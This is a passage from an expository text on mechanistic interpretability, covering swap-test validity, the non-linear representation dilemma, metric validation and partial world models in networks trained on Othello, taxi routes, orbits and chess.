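*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects these tests with philosophical accounts of representation. In their view, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a change of coordinates such as a rotation. An internal state then gets its content from the variable it corresponds to. They apply Harding's three conditions (information, use and misrepresentation) to the task with two pairs, where one variable indicates whether two faces have the same expression.

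A successful swap is evidence for the first two conditions together. If we transfer a state from a run with a matching pair of faces to one with a non-matching pair, and the answer changes as predicted, the state carried information about the match and the later layers used it. Neither decoding nor silencing can show both on its own. But a swap does not show that the state carries nothing else, as the example of the two words inside one "relation" shows.

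Misrepresentation is more difficult, because the problem of choosing between "horse" and "horse, or cow at night" arises again. Suppose one pair of different faces puts the network into the state it normally has for matching faces, and it gives the wrong answer. A second simple model that makes the same mistake would fit the network perfectly. Strictly speaking, the network implements that model, and under that model its answer is not an error.

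Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes have reason to prefer the model that fits less well. That model might be simpler and predict new cases better, or the larger system might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. These are good reasons, but swap scores don't measure them. Refining a hypothesis group by group could also make mistakes part of the meaning, because a group that fits badly may consist of inputs the network gets wrong.

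Both Li and colleagues and the 2021 study discarded inputs that the network answered incorrectly, so that failed swaps would count against the hypothesis. This practice is reasonable for testing an alignment, but it removes the most useful evidence about misrepresentation, which is the ordinary mistakes it is supposed to explain. An experimenter could set those inputs aside, find the alignment on the correctly answered ones, and then replace the suspect state in a wrong answer with one that has the right value. If the answer became correct, that would be good evidence that the mistake arose at or before that state.

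The account also allows some surprising vehicles. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit in which one part records whether the first pair matches, while another computes the final answer directly from all four objects and passes it to the output. Nothing records whether the second pair matches, though we could infer it from the other two values. After a suitable change of coordinates, this circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that compares two relations. But "setting" the first relation now means rewriting the rule the second part uses to compute its answer. If we swap only the value of the first part, the output never changes. This ordinary swap seems the better guide to whether a system uses a state.

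Geiger, Harding and Icard accept such cases as implementation in a minimal sense, even though almost any network implements any algorithm in this sense if the change of coordinates is unrestricted. They think an explanation should also predict what the system will do on new inputs. Suppose a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by first judging whether each pair matches. The child should also succeed with pairs of arrows that point up or down, provided that they can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the internal state represented sameness only for a limited range of things. The corresponding test for a network is to learn the rotation on shapes and faces, keep it fixed, and run the swaps on arrows.

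## Whether swap tests can be passed too easily

Rotating a layer's activations before a swap can reveal variables that no single unit holds. But a more flexible translation also makes it easier to appear to find a variable the network doesn't have. A high score is evidence that a network has a variable only if a network without it would have scored lower.

### The triviality worry

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical system performs any computation. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock warming in the sun goes through four slightly different states in that time. If we count the rock's first and third states as A and its second and fourth as B, the rock has gone through the program's sequence.

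Philosophers responded by asking for more than a matching sequence. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, David Chalmers required that a computation's states have parts, that each part correspond to a part of the system, and that the system's parts affect each other as the computation specifies. The rock fails because we have no reason to think it would have gone through the right states if the program had received a different input. Swap tests seem to meet this stricter demand, since they check what a network does after an intervention. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that these tests can still be trivial.

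### Why an unrestricted map always works

An alignment map is the function that says which pattern of activations counts as which variable of the simple model. The rotations in distributed alignment search are one kind. The map has to be reversible, so that we can convert a swapped state back into activations. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible function and prove that a network then passes every swap test for any simple model that gives the right answers, under five assumptions:

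1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we could with all sentences or all digital photographs of a given size.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
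5. The network answers every input correctly.

These are fairly mild. For the second, they prove that a language model with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding.

We can see how the proof works in a network that copies p into H₁ and q into H₂, then outputs H₁ + H₂ − 1.5. An output above 0 counts as "true", so the network computes "p and q". Consider an odd hypothesis about it: the network first works out V, whether p and q differ, and answers "true" if q is true and V is false. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. We can build a map that makes the network pass:

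1. Number the four activation patterns that the inputs produce, and give each pattern two new coordinates, both equal to its number. The pattern for (true, true) becomes (1, 1) and the one for (false, true) becomes (3, 3). Either coordinate alone now identifies the input, so we can look up V from the first.
2. Swap the first coordinate. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, this gives (1, 3), which no input produces.
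3. Work out what the hypothesis predicts. V is false in the source and q is true in the base, so the answer should be "true".
4. Pick an unused pattern that leads to this answer, such as H₁ = H₂ = 0.9, and let the map translate (1, 3) into it. The network outputs 0.3, or "true".

There are 12 such mixed pairs, and we can fill them all in the same way. The network then passes every swap, although it never computes whether p and q differ. We worked out the predictions ourselves and wrote them into the map. The full proof repeats these steps layer by layer. Unused patterns always remain, because uncountably many patterns lead to any given answer, while the set of swapped states is countable. No rotation of H₁ and H₂ passes all these swaps, so the odd hypothesis fails if we allow only rotations.

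### Near-perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps, much as distributed alignment search trains a rotation. They first returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Scores fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, as in the original experiment, but were near perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The variable's apparent location therefore depended on the kind of map.

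They also tried networks with random weights, which could not do the task. The most flexible map still passed over 80% of swaps in its best run, whereas guessing would pass about half.

A second task used sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other, such as "Ann and Bob met at the shop. Bob gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Ann". The hypothesis was that an internal variable records whether the names come in the order Ann, Bob, Ann or Ann, Bob, Bob. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn the task. With non-linear maps, untrained versions of all four passed essentially every swap. These untrained models break the theorem's fifth assumption, so the success must come from the map, which had learned to pick activations that produce the right name.

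In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose which variables each network would store, so they knew the right answer. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" are logically equivalent but use different intermediate variables. They trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate variables in its second layer, and another to store the second formula's.

| Variables the network learned to store | Score for those variables, linear map | Score for the rival variables, linear map | Non-linear map |
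|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b), (b and c) | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference |
| b, (a or c) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% for both |

This result is more damaging than those from random networks because both networks could do the task, and the flexible map still couldn't be used to tell which method they had learned.

### The dilemma

A researcher who allows only linear maps, such as rotations, assumes that the network stores its variables along directions. If that assumption is wrong, the test will miss variables that the network stores in other ways. Allowing any map avoids the assumption, but the researcher can then confirm nearly any hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had the same argument over how powerful a probe should be, and had hoped that interventions would settle it.

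We can't assume that every representation is linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence in onion-like layers, where the size of each symbol's contribution, rather than its direction, encodes the symbol's position. They also say that nobody has yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This gives some support for linear maps in those models, but less than it seems to, because most of the searches they describe looked only for linear structure.

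### Limiting the map's complexity

One reply is to prefer simple maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% from the start of training onward. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. These results may suggest that training gradually gave the variable a simple form. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they cannot justify it formally, and there is no principle for deciding how much extra accuracy would justify adding a layer to the map. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even they may compute part of the answer themselves.

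We can make comparisons without such a principle. If the same kind of map scores equally well on an untrained copy of the network, its score isn't evidence of what training produced. The experiment with the two formulas suggests a second comparison, against a rival set of variables. With linear maps, the correct variables scored about 25 points higher than the rival in one network and 35 in the other, but with non-linear maps this advantage almost disappeared. The advantage is more informative than the score itself, although it depends on how different the rival is.

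### Testing the map on new kinds of input

The table of 12 mixed pairs would be useless for an input we hadn't included, which suggests testing maps on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues kept test sentences separate from training sentences, but the same names appeared in both. When they tested with different names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still passed every swap on the trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well.

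What counts as a new input therefore matters a lot. In the task with pairs of objects, each object was a list of four numbers drawn from a continuous range, so practically every test input was new. The map for the untrained network still passed more than 80% of swaps. Testing on a new set of names exposed a map that does the task itself, but fresh samples of the same kind don't rule out such a map. They didn't separate the two equivalent formulas either.

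### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. They think the proof shows how to control the network, since anyone with the map can set any variable of the simple model and get the predicted answer. They count this as implementation only in the minimal sense described earlier. They expect it to explain behaviour on new inputs or after further training only if the map uses states "native to how the system works".

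They are right to separate implementation from explanation, but the appeal to control seems weak. Anyone who can write arbitrary activations into a layer can produce any answer they like without a hypothesis about variables. In the example with p and q, we use the odd hypothesis to choose which answer to produce, and the map then produces it. It is also unclear how to recognise a "native" state in advance. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect suitable restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks.

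They are also reassured that the maps are hard to find, writing that reversible networks could not learn them. That holds only for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object as it is, where scores stayed near 50%. The maps for the other hypotheses were learnable, even in untrained language models. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for the first hypothesis, since the first object does seem to be identifiable from the hidden activations. If so, a test may also fail because the map is too limited, even if the hypothesis about the network is true.

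The concession matters a great deal for claims about representation. If a state gets its content from the variable it corresponds to, and an unrestricted map can make it correspond to almost any variable, then correspondence alone doesn't give the state any particular content.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Even a simple rotation can mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023 how a swap along a chosen direction can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the feature that the researcher had in mind. A network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. Its input x is either 1 or −1:

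H₁ = x

H₂ = 0

H₃ = x

output = 2H₂ + H₃

H₁ carries x but has no effect on the output. H₂ could affect the output but is 0 for every input. The network gets its answer entirely from H₃. To swap along the direction that mixes H₁ and H₂ equally, we change both units by the same amount until their sum matches its value in the source. If the base is 1 and the source is −1, each unit falls by 1, so H₁ becomes 0 and H₂ becomes −1. The output is then 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, just as it would be if this direction held x.

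| What we swap | Output (base 1, source −1) |
|---|---|
| H₁ alone | 1 |
| H₂ alone | 1 |
| The mixture of H₁ and H₂ | −1 |
| H₃ alone | −1 |

The swap takes information from H₁, a unit that the network doesn't use, and sends it through another unit that the network never uses either. This makes the information in H₁ look used. The problem matters particularly for partly met conditions, because H₁ clearly meets the condition on information but not the one on use.

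Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating swaps rather than from a fundamental flaw in the method. Sutter and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also argue, as do Frederik Jørgensen and colleagues, that whether something is an illusion depends on how causation is defined. This seems correct but incomplete. The mixed direction can control the output, so it is a cause if causation is defined only by what would happen if we changed it. But a claim that the network represents x there is usually about the network's ordinary operation, in which that direction contributes nothing.

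We can often test this directly by dividing the chosen direction into the part that later layers respond to (H₂ in the example) and the part they ignore (H₁). Swapping only the part they respond to has no effect here, because H₂ is the same in both runs. If the direction included H₃ instead of H₂, that swap would still work. Checking whether the swap produces activations that never otherwise occur, such as an H₂ of −1, also helps, but it isn't decisive because legitimate swaps can create new combinations too.

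### Testing the metrics on systems with known answers

Researchers can also check a metric by applying it where they already know which explanation is right. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests over thirty metrics on ten simulated systems, including a gas of colliding particles, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s microprocessor and a small language-model-like network compiled from a known program. It pairs each system with an accepted high-level description, such as the ideal gas law, and with deliberately broken versions of that description. Measures of matching output, shared information and similar internal structure did not reliably separate the valid descriptions from the broken ones, while measures based on interventions did best.

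But not all the interventional measures did well. In six smaller tests with planted faults, interchange intervention accuracy, the usual swap score, detected only two. One reason is that it checks only the output, so an intermediate variable can be wrong without lowering the score. Méloux and colleagues propose another measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, which detected all six:

error = average of D(values the simple model predicts, values translated from the detailed system)

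D measures the difference between the two sets of values, and the measure averages it over many interventions, including some that set several variables at once. It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also includes a "faithfulness test", which disturbs the parts of the system that the hypothesis leaves out. If five units hold everything relevant to a decision, disturbing the other units should not change the decision. Without this test, the measure missed two of the six faults, including one in which an omitted variable affected the result through an exclusive-or.

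Observational measures unsurprisingly missed the planted faults, which were designed to be invisible to observation or to appear only under particular interventions. Only two of the main benchmark systems had omitted parts to disturb, so most of the evidence for the faithfulness test comes from the small planted examples. The test can also be too strict, because it disturbs continuous variables with random noise. Noise in the dormant unit H₂ would change the output and count against the correct hypothesis that H₃ holds x. Setting omitted units only to values they take on other inputs would avoid this.

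Méloux and colleagues also say that their measure is applied to a given alignment map and doesn't stop someone from contriving one complex enough to pass. It therefore improves the test of a particular map but doesn't resolve the non-linear dilemma.

In their experiments, about 30 interventions exposed most of the broken descriptions, but rare errors took more. One false hypothesis failed only when the first item in a list was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to expose it grew in proportion to the length of the list. If a state fails on one input in a hundred, we need about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, whatever the network's size.

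### Certifying a score

Most swap scores come from a sample of inputs and swaps, and researchers often watch the score as it accumulates. Stopping when it looks good makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests n fixed in advance, a simple interval extends on either side of the estimate by:

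√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. With 5,000 tests and a δ of 0.05, the formula gives about 0.019. The version that allows continual checking gives 0.046. Asiaee also uses a method that narrows the interval faster when the scores vary little, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in these experiments.

Asiaee applied this to a handwritten-digit classifier after reducing one of its layers from 512 units to 256 in various ways. The score is how often the reduced and original networks gave the same answer after corresponding swaps. Each retained unit had either a 10% or a 50% chance of being swapped.

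| How the layer was reduced | 10% of units swapped | 50% of units swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With the milder swaps, all three could be certified as at least 0.90 faithful, the best of them after only 64 tests, but none could be with the harsher swaps. The networks were the same in both columns, so calling a simple model "90% faithful" means little without describing the swaps.

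In GPT-2 small, Asiaee gave selected attention heads their normal activations in an otherwise corrupted run and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name returned. Three heads restored 96.4% of it and thirteen restored 97.2%. The intervals are narrow, so a few heads are clearly enough to restore most of the behaviour. The other ten could still carry much of the information, since they could hold copies of it.

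Asiaee says explicitly that the method certifies the estimate, not the choice of metric or simple model. So we could use it to certify with high confidence that an untrained language model passes nearly all swaps under a flexible map.

### Controls for claims of partial representation

An intermediate score is especially hard to interpret, because a weak map can make a complete representation look partial, and a powerful map can make an absent representation look partial or even complete. Researchers should therefore choose the kinds of map before seeing the results and report a score for each. They should also report scores for the same maps on an untrained copy of the network and with a rival set of variables.

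The other controls depend on the sense of "partial". For partial coverage, suppose a map passes swaps for dots in bright light but fails for dots in dim light. The network may not store the dot's position in dim light, or may store it along a different direction. To find out which, we can fit a second map to dim trials only, leaving out some quarters of the screen, and test it on the quarters we left out. If it succeeds there but fails on an untrained network, the network does store the position in dim light and the first map missed it. Each lighting condition also needs its own confidence interval.

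To test for a partial share, we have to swap the units outside the proposed group as well as those inside it. Swapping the group shows what it can do, and swapping the rest shows whether the network also relies on information elsewhere. If we search 100 groups and report the best, a simple way to correct for the number of groups is to require 99.95% confidence for each instead of 95%.

In testing whether a network uses information that a probe can read, the most important control is to swap only the part of the direction that later layers respond to. If the state is noisy, swaps will sometimes fail even with the right map. We can estimate how often they should fail by measuring how often the state is wrong on ordinary inputs, then compare that estimate with the observed failure rate.

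## Networks that hold only part of a world model

We need to know what the whole of something would be before we can say that a network represents only part of it. Nobody can list everything that a language model trained on the internet might represent, but researchers can train networks on sequences from small worlds, such as board games and street maps, in which they know every state and every legal change. They can then compare the true world with the network's "world model", meaning internal states that stand for this world and change along with it.

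### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter squares all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. They didn't give it the rules or any information about a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorising games doesn't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the training data left out all games that began with one particular opening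 move out of the four possible.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer, but a probe with a hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% in the best layer. On an untrained network, both kinds were wrong on at least 25%. To test whether the network used the board, they adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square, let the network finish, and compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits worked at least as well for boards that legal play can never produce. The adjustment aimed only at the probe's reading of the board and not at the predicted moves, so it is less likely that the edit simply wrote the right answer into the network, as a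 flexible alignment map can.

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for the old labels. Whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, an exclusive-or that a linear probe can't compute from its two parts. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that Othello-GPT represented only part of the board. Editing also became simpler, because adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors per case.

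The result doesn't seem limited to one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer version. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99% accuracy.

### A board built from local rules

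An ordinary program would work out the board by replaying the game, but a game can last 60 moves and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 project report, suggests that the model combines many local rules instead. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one such rule shifts the labels for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc at A4 may well have captured its neighbours. When it is wrong, the correct labels appear only in later layers, as other rules outweigh it.

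Further rules determine which moves are legal from the state of the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detect 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used decision trees to search for such rules. Trees with at most four successive questions about the board explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

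Singh and colleagues also removed the neurons for one pattern that made a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore have the specific effects that their rules predict. But in most positions with the pattern, the move's probability did not fall that far, so other parts of the network must also support the move.

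Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network has a second way to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, a linear readout could sometimes recover the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where it could recover the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet editing the network's board representation in late positions still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors per case, so the network still used that representation.

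### Legal turns without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained similar networks on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. Almost all of their top predictions were legal turns, and probes identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of examples.

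Predicting legal turns is weak evidence that a network has a map. Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of four positions and moves one position left (L) or right (R) at a time, without stepping off the ends. A network that stores only the last move and always predicts its reverse will never predict an illegal move, because the walker can always return to its previous position. The network gets a perfect score for legality without representing the walker's position.

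Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They treat the world as a finite automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that if an automaton has no duplicate states, some sequence of moves will be legal from one of any two states and illegal from the other. This leads to two tests:

- Compression: two routes to the same state should allow the same continuations. R and RRL both lead to position 2, but our network allows only L after the first and only R after the second.
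- Distinction: routes to different states should allow different continuations. R leads to position 2 and RR to position 3. Both positions allow L or R next, but only position 2 allows two more moves to the right. Our network treats the two routes alike because both end in R.

To score a network, they look at the shortest continuations that separate two routes, meaning that they are allowed after the first but not after the second:

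recall = (true separating continuations that also separate the routes in the network) / (all true separating continuations)

precision = (the network's separating continuations that are truly separating) / (all the network's separating continuations)

Among continuations of at most two moves, only RR truly separates position 2 from position 3. Our network misses it, so its recall is 0. In the compression test, the network wrongly treats L as separating R from RRL, so its precision is 0. A trained network gives every turn some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each turn in it has a probability above 1%.

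They also tested detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability, while making sure the taxi could still reach its destination.

| | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
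| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of steps | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the routes that each network generated, adding a false street only when they couldn't explain a route without one. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's. They concluded that the network didn't just make occasional errors, but had an incoherent world model.

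Othello-GPT did better on the same tests. The version trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, but the version trained on championship games did badly. In both worlds, networks trained on more varied sequences recovered more of the structure.

### A second look at the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely faithful map in the internal states of the random-walk network. They found a direction in activation space for each intersection, and could use these directions to identify 99.6% of intersections correctly at least nine times out of ten. They then replaced the direction for the taxi's current intersection with that of another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. With random intersections as a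 control, this happened in 8% of cases.

A map must include where each turn leads, as well as the intersections and their legal turns. To test whether the network represents these connections, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection, supplied a turn, and looked for the intersection whose direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. Since there are thousands of intersections to choose from, the result is good evidence that the network represents connections, although less completely than it represents places.

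They trace the illegal turns to errors about the taxi's location. More than 4,500 directions share a small part of the activation space, so when the signal for the true intersection is weak, noise can make another intersection's direction more active. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still far from its destination. This was true of 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of states in the rides used to draw the map. Many of these errors don't cause illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

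If this explanation is right, strengthening the true intersection's direction should repair the behaviour. Doing so raised the proportion of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These results support the explanation but don't show that it is complete, because about two thirds of the shortfall in compression remained. A stronger or better-placed edit might have removed more. The improvement in legality is also weaker evidence than it seems, since strengthening an intersection's direction would favour its legal turns even in a network that had only a list.

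Low scores on the compression test may reflect difficulty later in the route rather than a failure to represent the current intersection. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network's activations indicated the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination further away, which made the continuations longer, reduced the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

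The networks trained on shortest routes, by contrast, seem to represent just part of the map. Only 13% of intersections in one network and 17% in the other met the same standard of decoding, though both networks had a usable internal indication of which way the destination lay. Vafa and colleagues' probe located the taxi in over 90% of examples, but they used a different decoder and averaged over examples, which may have given more weight to busy intersections.

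Changing the training can give a network more of the world model. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that training a network to predict the next item does not inherently push it to represent different histories that lead to the same state in the same way, so they also train it to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size and found that this added training raised the proportion of next intersections that a probe could identify from 82% to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several steps at once improved compression on the shortest-route data.

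### From orbits to forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as:

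F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas to fit the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). The program found the correct law when it was applied to the predictions of a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

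That comparison was not entirely fair. The path of a small planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, so the network had little chance to learn that mass, which the force depends on. Acceleration would have been a better target because the planet's mass cancels out. This weakens the evidence from force strengths across solar systems, but along a single orbit the mass affects only the scale of the force.

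In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the original network failed to learn Newton's law because of its input format. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. A linear readout of the learned representations of these symbols recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise for calculating distances reliably. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to make the predictions stable. With a long history of positions, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When it could use only the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. The original failure therefore doesn't show that such networks can't learn the law. An ellipse is also a coherent model of an orbit, so a network that hasn't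 learned Newton's law may still have learned more than a collection of rules.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello by training networks further on small datasets in which the answer depended only on the board. They scored how consistently the networks gave the same answers for identical boards, with 1 as a perfect score. The transformer, the type of network used for Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 after training on Othello games, while an untrained one scored 0.71. When they trained networks to output the board, the networks' boards often contained mistakes but still implied exactly the right legal moves. On the four-position line, the corresponding mistake would be confusing positions 2 and 3.

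These results are compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT. The edits test whether a board state controls the moves that the network was trained to predict, while further training tests whether the network readily uses that state for other purposes. A state can control those moves without being readily used for anything else, which is a reason to specify the task when we call the state a representation.

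### An incomplete model, or only rules?

Local rules and a world model can exist in the same network. In Othello-GPT, some rules compute the board state and others use it. A commenter on the 2024 report argues that an ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like many unrelated checks if they all ran at once. The question is whether the rules share a state that represents the world or each go directly from the history to a prediction.

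One way to test whether a network has a shared board or only separate rules is to change the supposed state once and check all the consequences. If there is a shared board, changing the owner of one disc should change whether the network treats each affected move as legal. No single edit should do this if there are only separate rules, unless it also alters each rule. Othello-GPT passes this test. Its success on impossible boards is weaker evidence of a shared board than it seems, because a local rule would also work on a board that was impossible only because of discs elsewhere.

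The pattern of failures can also help distinguish an incomplete map from a set of rules about routes. If a network's map lacks certain intersections, swaps of internal states should fail at those places whatever route the taxi took, and sorting inputs into interchange-consistent groups would reveal this. If the network has only rules about routes, failures should depend on the route, even when two routes end at the same place. But failures would also depend on the route if the network had a map and tracked the taxi's location unreliably. We can test for this by restoring the correct location and checking whether the later turns become correct. For the random-walk network they often did, so an imperfect map and unreliable tracking explain its behaviour better than rules alone.

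The evidence from chess is harder to judge. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games. The networks trained on the most data made legal moves in at least 99.75% of ordinary test positions. Networks were then tested against an opponent that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. Against a network trained on human games, it succeeded in just under 40% of games, but in 86% when play began with 60 random moves.

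Probes could still recover the board. In attacks designed to mislead the probe, at least 80% of the illegal moves by the networks with the most data were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded. These networks therefore had the information needed to reject those moves but did not use it. Balogh and Jelasity also found that changing the final layer to improve the decoded board would have almost no effect on the predicted move. They infer that the decoded board plays no causal part in the predictions of most of these networks. However, they probed only the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board. Editing the board in the middle layers, as in the Othello experiments, would better test whether it affects the networks' moves.
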